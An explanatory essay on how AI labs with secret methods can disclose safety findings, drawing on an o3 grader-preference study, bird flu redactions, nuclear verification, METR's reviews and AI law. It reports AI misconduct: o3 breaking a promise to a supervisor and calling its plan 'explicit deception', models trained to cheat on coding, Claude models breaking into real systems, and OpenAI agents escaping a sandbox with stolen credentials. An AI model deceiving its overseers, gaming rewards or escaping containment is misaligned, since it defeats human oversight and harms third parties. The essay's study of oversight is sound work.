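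The team generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and textbooks and trained a copy of the model on them. In one version, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described only each authority's preferences and never how AI models respond, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The authorities had to conflict because, in early trials, models that learned one authority's preferences tended to attribute them to the others too.

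Both copies then faced a programming task that required a certain editing tool. To get access to the tool, they had to promise a supervisor never to use it. A copy of a late o3 checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing rather than honesty therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 late in training and by about two early on.

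The team disclosed a good deal:

- how it generated the documents, with examples, and the training settings it used for open models;
- descriptions of 19 tests and the formula for comparing the two copies;
- results for all four checkpoints;
- excerpts from o3's private reasoning, including one in which the model called its own plan "explicit deception";
- the study's weaknesses, including that it covered a single training run and that the team had picked the most striking excerpts.

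OpenAI kept the checkpoints themselves. The paper's main text also does not explain which tasks, rewards and update rule produced them.

Outsiders can therefore repeat the method but not the finding about o3. The team made the method easier to trust by trying it on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. It trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, then checked whether the test correctly identified each one. It mostly did, although the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

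The team ran a harder check on two open models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained in a way that taught them to cheat on programming tasks. It used a harmless choice of coding style and measured how much more often a model chose a style when the grader favoured it than when a competing authority did. Learning to cheat raised this gap from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

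These checks show that the test measures something real, but they can't confirm its result for o3. When vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and found no effect, the reason was unclear. The team had warned that they needed many attempts to get the documents right, and that finding no effect in a new model might only mean the setup was poor. An outsider with access to the o3 checkpoints could have run the same setup on both models to find out whether the setup was at fault.

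OpenAI also gave away little by publishing, because it had released o3 fifteen months earlier, and DeepSeek and others had long since published similar training methods. SSI would reveal more with the same paper, because readers could infer from a study of whether a system pleases its grader that the system has a grader. In the hypothetical search through 64 directions, a rival could then rule out every method that learns without a reward.

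### The bird flu papers

When research includes details that are too dangerous to publish, an obvious solution is to publish the conclusion and share the details privately with people who need them. Biologists and the US government tried this in 2011 with two papers on H5N1 bird flu.

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people but often kills those it does. By February 2013 the World Health Organization had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013). Nearly all the patients had caught it from poultry, and nobody knew whether the virus could evolve to spread easily between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each found genetic changes that let a version of the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for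 people. Kawaoka put a modified H5N1 protein into the 2009 swine flu virus, and the hybrid did not kill the ferrets. Fouchier modified H5N1 itself and passed it from one ferret to the next until it could spread on its own.

Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. In December 2011, all 23 members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended removing key details from both papers (Holtcamp, 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). The board wanted health officials to know that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, without showing anyone how to make it so. Researchers with a need to know would get the details separately.

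Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* that the board had no legal power over either journal. Both agreed anyway, but *Science* wanted a written plan for giving the details to "all those responsible scientists who request it". The government announced that it was working on a way to do so, according to a National Academies timeline.

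It never found one in time. One of the laboratories was Dutch and one of the journals was international, so no authority was both able and willing to decide who should get the details, as *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains. American policy also treated fundamental research as either public or classified, and the only way to redact a paper was to invoke export controls, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function Research of Concern*. But those controls would have kept the information from health officials abroad, as *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* points out, and those officials were the people most likely to encounter the virus first.

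In February 2012, after a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva, 22 scientists and officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The board met again in March and considered revised manuscripts and new information, some of it secret. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some corrections. In its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable anyone to misuse the research soon, that knowing the mutations might help officials watch for dangerous strains, and that American censorship could damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper could still directly help someone make a dangerous virus. Board member Ken Berns explained to Holtcamp that officials "couldn't make redaction work". *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science*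 published Fouchier's in June.

When the NSABB reversed itself, it still asked for a secure way to share such details in future. Its first plan had failed largely because nobody had built one before it was needed. A lab is better placed because it owns its details and can decide who sees them. But it should make the arrangements when a project begins, because it is very hard to control where copies of a paper go once it is written. The American government drew a similar lesson and began reviewing risky biology research before funding it. Epstein points out that even the 2024 version of its policy covers only government-funded research, so a similar rule for AI would not cover a privately funded company like SSI.

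The flu papers were also hard to redact because defenders and attackers both wanted the list of mutations. To get around this, Kawaoka suggested that health officials focus more on the traits that mutations produce than on particular mutations. The refund lab's morning test similarly detects an assistant that has stopped asking permission, whatever change to the weights caused it.

### A warning about encryption

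In December 2026, two AI labs tried to publish a remedy for security weaknesses without describing the weaknesses themselves. On 2 December, US agencies announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The findings were about the security of other people's software rather than how the models themselves might fail, but a lab with a secret method could announce its safety findings in the same way.

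The companies said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not name an affected algorithm, describe their methods or give exact dates of discovery. They recommended moving quickly to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. These standards use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. An administrator can follow this advice without knowing what is wrong with the old system, just as banks could use DES without knowing about differential cryptanalysis.

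Attackers can still learn from the announcement that the weaknesses exist, that AI models can find them, and that two companies did so independently. They can also rule out the newer standards. The companies added that the weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, which removed a cause for public alarm but may also have kept attackers from searching in the wrong place.

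The US government received reports of the weaknesses, but the public has to take their seriousness on trust, which the official warnings did not make easy. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), three agencies including the National Security Agency (NSA) found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice the same day called the discoveries "a significant threat". Both could be true, but an administrator deciding whether to replace a working system this month or next year would want more detail. Kaminsky faced the same difficulty in 2008.

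The best public evidence is that Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the move of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Doing this is expensive and disruptive, so it is more convincing than a statement alone. A lab that finds a fault in its own kind of system could offer similar evidence by visibly changing how it uses the system.

### Locks for a rival's weapons

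Whether a lab can share a remedy without revealing its method depends on how closely the two are linked. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied a version of this problem in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), which examines when nuclear powers help their rivals keep weapons safe and secure. A country has a strong interest in preventing an accidental or unauthorised launch by an enemy, but explaining a safety device may also help the enemy build better weapons.

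One such device is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. In the early 1960s, American officials wanted the Soviet Union to adopt similar locks, so they told Soviet officials about their own. The early locks were fairly simple additions to a weapon, so the Americans could explain the idea without explaining how the bomb worked, and Soviet engineers could design their own version.

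Later locks were part of the weapon's internal design, so explaining them fully would have revealed part of it. The United States did not share these locks with China in the 1990s or with Pakistan after the September 2001 attacks, though it gave Pakistan other help with nuclear security. Ding argues that sharing such complex technology takes more than willing leaders. Much of the necessary knowledge is hard to write down, so engineers from both countries have to work together, with enough trust and experience to know what they can safely discuss. American and Russian laboratories developed such relationships in the 1990s and worked together for years.

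The refund lab's payment software is like an early nuclear weapon lock, and its training remedy is like a later one because it is part of the nightly update. The comparison suggests that a lab should look for external remedies early, while its safety measures are still separate enough to share. But a superintelligent system, unlike a nuclear weapon, might find a way around an external lock.

### Proving a claim without showing the evidence

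Outsiders can verify some claims without trusting the company that makes them or knowing its method. If a company says it can factor large numbers, it can publish the factors of one that a sceptic has chosen. Anyone can check that 53 × 61 = 3,233 without knowing how the company found 53 and 61. Zero-knowledge proofs convince a sceptic that a claim is true and reveal nothing else, so the company could even prove that it knew the factors without showing them.

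Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston applied this idea to disarmament in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). An inspector wants to know that a country is dismantling a real warhead, but the country won't reveal the design. Firing neutrons through the warhead and counting how many reach each detector would identify it, but the counts would also show its shape.

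The country therefore loads each detector with a count beforehand. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 200 neutrons reach the detector behind its densest part and 700 reach one behind a thinner part. The country secretly starts the first detector at 800 and the second at 300. After the test, every detector shows about 1,000, so the inspector sees a uniform image that doesn't reveal the warhead's design. A fake that let 500 neutrons through the dense part would produce a count of about 1,300 there, far outside the random variation of about 32.

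A dishonest country might load the detectors to suit its fake. To prevent this, the country must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which to use on the suspect warhead and which on a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. If one set suits the fake, the inspector has a 50% chance of using it on the genuine warhead and exposing the trick. After ten independent rounds, the country's chance of escaping detection is 1 in 1,024.

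An AI lab could prove some things in a similar way. It would publish a hash of the assistant's weights, outsiders would then choose 400 requests, and the lab would prove that the assistant with that hash gave the reported answers. The hash has to come first because a lab that had seen the requests could train the assistant to pass. Cryptographers have built such proofs for language models, although producing one takes far more computing than running the model. The usual versions hide the weights but not the architecture, which may be part of the secret for SSI. Hiding both is possible in principle but takes even more computing.

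Proving that a system is safe is much harder than proving that one warhead matches another. The inspector has a genuine warhead for comparison, but nobody has a superintelligence that everyone agrees is safe. A fixed set of measurements is enough to establish that the warheads match, while an assistant that passes 400 requests may fail on the next one. A proof also needs an exact statement, such as "the assistant asked a manager in all 400 cases". Cryptography can't supply the missing precision in a claim like "the assistant will treat customers fairly".

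Continual learning adds another difficulty because every nightly update changes the hash and makes the previous day's proof out of date. The lab could produce a new proof every morning, or prove that each update followed a rule it had committed to in advance, but outsiders would still not know whether the secret rule was good. The refund limit is easier to verify because the payment software does not learn and the lab can publish that software's code.

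## Showing the method to a few trusted outsiders

Cryptographic proofs work only for exactly stated claims. To support a vaguer claim, such as that a new method is unlikely to produce dishonest systems, a lab could let a few outsiders study the method in confidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic argued for such access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wrote that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of that material could help malicious actors and some, such as information about training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see the material and share their evidence and reasoning with the public.

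An outsider who had read all the refund lab's records could tell the public whether the lab had left anything important out of its papers. Readers could never find that out for themselves.

### How to judge a secret without taking it

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described a paradox in the sale of information. A buyer can't tell what a secret is worth without seeing it, but after seeing it no longer needs to pay. Similarly, a safety evaluator can't judge whether the refund lab's nightly update is dangerous without learning how it works, and can't forget what they learned before inspecting a competitor's system or going to work for that competitor.

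The evaluator is easier to trust than Arrow's buyer in one respect, because an organisation that doesn't build AI has little use for the method. The main risk is a leak. If each of SSI's 50 or so employees has a 99% chance of keeping the secret, the chance that they all keep it is about 60%. Adding six equally reliable outsiders would lower that to 57%, and adding six who each have a 95% chance of keeping it would lower it to 44%.

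Attackers could also steal the method from the outsiders. In August 2026, METR, the evaluation group that works most closely with the large labs, disclosed two security incidents from that spring (METR, 2026). Attackers stole a key that gave them free use of public models, and someone later probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. A lab can reduce this risk by having evaluators work on the lab's own computers, so the files never leave.

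SSI has solved Arrow's problem at least once, by showing Nvidia some of its research before Nvidia invested. Their joint announcement of July 2026 didn't say how much Nvidia saw or on what terms. Nvidia was a fairly safe choice because it earns most of its money from chips, and its customers would stop telling it their plans if it shared those plans with others. But its customers include SSI's competitors, and the two companies said they would use SSI's insights to improve Nvidia's future computing platforms. If SSI's method needs an unusual sort of chip, competitors might learn something from what Nvidia builds next.

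Nvidia was deciding whether to invest, which is a different question from whether the method is safe. SiliconANGLE lists Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, among SSI's other main backers, but there is no public sign that Alphabet has seen the research.

There is also no public record of a safety evaluator or government body getting the access that Nvidia got. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluations, which include models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, but none from SSI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. SSI may have arranged such access privately, but it could say so without revealing anything about its method. SSI has shown its research to an investor,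 so it would struggle to argue that the work is too secret for any evaluator to see.

### What each level of access can establish

"Access" can mean anything from a questionnaire to a desk in the lab's office. An evaluator of the refund assistant might get any of the following.

| Access | What the evaluator could establish | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers | Whether the lab says that the assistant keeps learning after release, and how many faults it admits to withholding | Whether the answers are true and complete |
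| Queries to the model | How often the assistant skips the manager today | Why it does so, and what it will do next month |
| Internal workings | Which weights changed overnight, and whether a truth probe still works | What caused the change |
| Training records | That the lapses began after updates that counted thanks as success | Anything the lab didn't record |
| Staff interviews | Which remedies failed, and which worries nobody wrote down | What staff don't know or are afraid to mention |

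An evaluator can learn a lot by querying a familiar language model because years of experience with similar models help to interpret the answers. The evaluator wouldn't have that experience with a new method. If SSI's assistant passed every test, an evaluator who knew nothing about how it learned would have little idea whether it might fail a week later. Written answers to questions about the method would take little effort and be surprisingly useful. If the lab wrote "yes, the weights change every night", the evaluator would know to repeat every test.

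Some of the evaluator's usual tools may not work. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5, it used another AI to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. If SSI's systems don't write out their reasoning, an evaluator would have to rely more on their internal workings and training records, which reveal the most about the method.

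Who picks the records also matters. Suppose the refund assistant misbehaved badly on ten days last year. A lab that chooses which 30 days the evaluator sees can leave out all ten. If the evaluator chooses 30 days at random instead, the chance of missing all ten is 42%, and with 100 days it is 4%.

Preparing records for outside reviewers can reveal a fault before the reviewers examine them. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts to find these incidents. While preparing transcripts for METR in August, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. *An alignment assessment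 of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

Long visits matter more when a system keeps learning. An evaluator of the refund assistant would need to test it again after it had spent a month in shops, preferably with access to several shops' copies. The employee-like access that Anthropic began giving METR in October 2026 suits such a system better than a single test before release.

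### What evaluators have seen so far

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of how long the model could work alone, whether it schemed or deceived, and whether it could help with laboratory work or cyberattacks. METR, one of the testers, asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" to find out whether anything about GPT-5 would make METR's results misleading. For example, a developer might know that it had trained a model to make its reasoning look innocent, which a tester could easily miss. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in its measurements of GPT-5's abilities and in what it had learned from monitoring the model.

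A lab with an unpublished method could answer similar questions without explaining its update rule. But METR had to trust OpenAI's answers, and the public had to trust METR's description of them. METR's Sato later wrote that the published report left out some details and specific wording from the checklist, some longer extracts of GPT-5's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato added that none of these omissions affected METR's conclusions.

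Anthropic has gone further with its risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It gave METR drafts with and without redactions, internal documents and written answers, and let METR interview staff, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, it showed METR five passages removed from the public version of a later report and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). A reviewer who sees both versions can judge whether the cuts would mislead the public.

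An October 2026 review shows why that comparison is worth making. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR whether Anthropic's models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who had read only the public report would probably have had too favourable a view.

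The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without access to its systems. If a review this limited could correct the public impression, a lab wouldn't have to share everything for trusted access to be worthwhile. But Jurkovic and colleagues weren't confident that their methods would detect a higher risk, and more access might have helped.

METR got much more access for its next project, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to the report, Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the missing evidence could support several interpretations,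 so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

A reviewer of SSI's method would probably face even heavier redactions. If the most important safety finding concerned how the system generalises, the reviewer might be able to publish little more than "we have seen the evidence and we are worried." That would give the public a warning it doesn't have now, but other researchers could do very little with it.

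OpenAI and Anthropic tried a less revealing form of access in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Both companies relaxed some of their usual safeguards for the tests and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions on some tests of factual accuracy, while o3 and o4-mini declined far less often but made more mistakes.

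These evaluations brought in people with different habits and tests, and neither company had to explain how it trained its models. But the models were already on sale, so competitors could query them anyway. SSI would reveal much more by letting a competitor test an unreleased continual learner, because the competitor's staff could watch it learn. An evaluator with no models of its own would be a better choice, at least until the system was public.

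### Who chooses, pays and edits the reviewers

Labs currently choose their own reviewers. Anthropic says it is working with SecureBio, a nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm, and is in early discussions with others. It wants evaluators who have technical expertise, hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria are sensible, but a company that chooses its own reviewers can still pick the friendliest of those who qualify.

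METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and credits for using them. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, so it is unlikely to need labs' money, but it does need their cooperation. An evaluator that loses access after a harsh review can't do the next one, which could make it cautious even if no lab threatens to withdraw access.

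Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw.

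METR has nevertheless criticised the companies that gave it access. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, and said it expected Anthropic to change the public version. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Social ties have evidently not prevented disagreement, although readers can't tell what METR would have written without those ties.

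The lab's control over the final text has varied widely. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a confidentiality agreement. METR could read the model's raw reasoning and test a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published.

| METR's subject | The lab's power over the text | What the lab did |
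|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve it | Approved publication |
| Misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto it or redact any part | Redacted nothing, and suggested minor changes |
| AI-assisted research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Removed most of the most informative evidence |

The terms in the third row are arguably better for openness than those in the second, even though Anthropic removed nothing in the second. Readers can't measure the effect of the veto in the second row, because they never see a review that a lab has suppressed. In the third, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on them. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis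 by the six METR staff who now have employee-like access, company computers and office space.

A lab with a secret method could accept the same terms. It could still remove descriptions of the nightly update from the report, but not the reviewer's opinion of the update. It could also announce each review when it begins, so that the public would notice if the report never appeared.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works with METR, argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just trustworthy verdicts. Cotra thinks the science of keeping advanced AI under control is too immature for outsiders simply to certify a lab's claims, so they should investigate as scientists do. Publishing the evidence would let other labs copy what works, independent scientists join the discussion, and everyone judge whether the evaluators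 were any good. Cotra accepts that intellectual property and limited staff make complete openness impossible. When METR investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

Cotra's standard is hard for a lab like SSI to meet. Researchers at other companies tell Cotra that published safety documents rarely contain enough practical detail to be as helpful as they could be. For a new learning method, that detail would often be what the lab is keeping secret. Trusted access can therefore inform the public about a lab's risks, but it does much less to prepare other labs for the same faults.

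A small team may also miss things that a larger group would notice. Suppose six evaluators each have a 10% chance of spotting a certain fault in the refund assistant. If they work independently, there is a 47% chance that at least one of them will spot it. If 200 people read a published paper that shows them less, and each has only a 1% chance, the chance that at least one spots it is 87%. These numbers are invented, and experts who share an office hardly work independently, but the example suggests that a lab should choose reviewers with different backgrounds, since a shopkeeper might be more useful than a seventh machine-learning researcher.

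### The dismissals at OpenAI

Trusted access also depends on employees being willing to talk to the visitors. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact for the investigation.

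Korbak said OpenAI had told him the reason only verbally, and that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and on commitments between companies to ensure that advanced AI can be monitored. In a joint letter, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, said OpenAI had accused her of reading an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

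OpenAI has given a different account. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct, including clear violations of its rules on handling information. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes a public statement in which the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI has not published the specific violations.

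The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI was punishing Korbak for candour or responding in an ordinary way to a breach of confidentiality. His description of a private conversation could be accurate even if OpenAI had a legitimate complaint about what he shared, or how. OpenAI may also have legal reasons not to discuss former employees.

The dismissals could still make employees less candid. The three wrote that colleagues had become afraid to speak up, and that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. If staff think they could be fired for a misjudged message to an evaluator, they will say only what they are sure is allowed. The evaluator might still receive the same written documents, but the interviews would become much less useful.

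This risk would be greater at SSI, because a researcher there could hardly explain a failure without revealing something about how the system learns. Before any evaluator arrived, the lab could list in writing what staff may discuss freely, what they may discuss only on its premises and what they may not discuss at all. It could also let someone outside management hear disputes about a disclosure. These rules would protect the secret as well as the staff, since people who know the limits are less likely to reveal too much by accident.

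### What the law requires of a lab with no product

Governments could require access instead of waiting for an invitation. But most of the relevant laws apply to developers that have used a lot of computing power, earned a lot of money or released something.

SSI has an office in California, where the main law on advanced AI is SB 53, in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train, or start to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A lab with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 116 days. Later fine-tuning counts too, so a continual learner might pass the threshold while in use. The law doesn't explain how to add up the learning of separate copies.

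Developers above the line must report certain serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and must not punish employees responsible for safety who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. They must also publish a report when they release a new model. Only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks of using their models internally. SSI's billions from investors are not revenue, so it could train an enormous model without having to do either. The law's fines, up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to companies above that revenue threshold.

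Amendments earlier this year made New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similar to California's law. Its main duties also begin at $500 million in revenue, and developers have 72 hours to report an incident.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, which the same 10,000 chips could perform in under 12 days. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, and officials can demand documents or access to the model. But the Act mostly applies to models that companies offer in the EU, and it exempts research and development before release. A developer that plans to sell a model there must notify officials within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold, but a lab that doesn't plan to release the same model could keep it secret.

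The American government's 2026 testing framework also centres on releases. A June executive order called for a voluntary arrangement under which officials could see leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes how the government has since pressured developers so much that the system resembles licensing in practice. But the 30 days are counted back from a release, so the arrangement sets no date for a lab that releases nothing. Several companies have separately pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the accord binds only its signatories.

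| Rule | Main trigger | A lab like SSI, before any release |
|---|---|---|
| California, incident reports and whistleblowers | 10²⁶ operations | Covered if it starts a large enough training run |
| California, published safety framework | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Not covered |
| New York, main duties | Large models and $500 million in revenue | Not covered |
| European Union | Offering a model in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Mostly not covered |
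| US testing framework | A planned release | Not covered |

Computing power is the only one of these triggers that could apply to SSI now, and a new method might make it a poor measure of danger. Legislators chose the thresholds when more computation reliably produced more capable language models. If SSI found a way to learn as efficiently as people do, it might build something more capable with a tenth of the computation and stay below the threshold. California has asked its technology department to recommend changes to the definitions each year from 2027, but the department can hardly account for a method it doesn't know exists.

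The incident rules would also not cover most safety findings. California's definition includes, for example, a loss of control that injures someone, or a model that deceives its developers in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. A refund assistant that stops asking a manager fits neither description, so the lab would have no duty to report it, even if the cause was a general weakness in the learning method.

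### Trade secrets and competition law

None of these laws would force a lab to publish its method. California lets developers remove trade secrets from their public documents if they describe the kind of information they removed, justify removing it and keep the full version for five years. European officials must keep confidential any trade secrets they see. A lab could therefore accept much stricter duties to inform the government without giving its method to competitors, as long as the government kept its files secure.

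American trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, provided its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Showing a method to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement doesn't end that protection. The law also gives employees immunity if they confidentially disclose a secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to private evaluators like METR. An SSI employee worried about a dangerous but legal experiment would have no clear protection for telling such an evaluator about it without permission.

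Trade secret law does not stop a competitor from finding the same method independently or working it out from a lawfully bought product. A competitor already close to a similar method might therefore refuse to look at SSI's safety findings, because SSI could later accuse it of having taken the idea. Even if the refund lab offered its training remedy in confidence and in good faith, a competitor might decline to read it.

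Competition law adds to the difficulty. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies may usually exchange technical information for a legitimate purpose, and in 2014 the federal competition authorities said that properly designed exchanges about cybersecurity threats were unlikely to raise antitrust problems. A warning that nightly updates can erase a safety habit resembles a cybersecurity warning. It would be riskier for several labs to agree to delay their products until they had fixed the fault, because that would limit what customers could buy.

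OpenAI, Anthropic and Google evidently think their safety talks can stay within these rules. But Cotra writes that it is very hard, socially and legally, for companies to exchange detailed information privately, and that they mostly learn about each other's work from what they publish. An independent evaluator can help by telling each lab which faults to check for without passing on recipes, prices or release dates. It would still have to be careful about what its questions reveal. If METR spent a month at SSI and then asked OpenAI whether its models' weights changed overnight, OpenAI's researchers might guess that the question came from METR's time at SSI.
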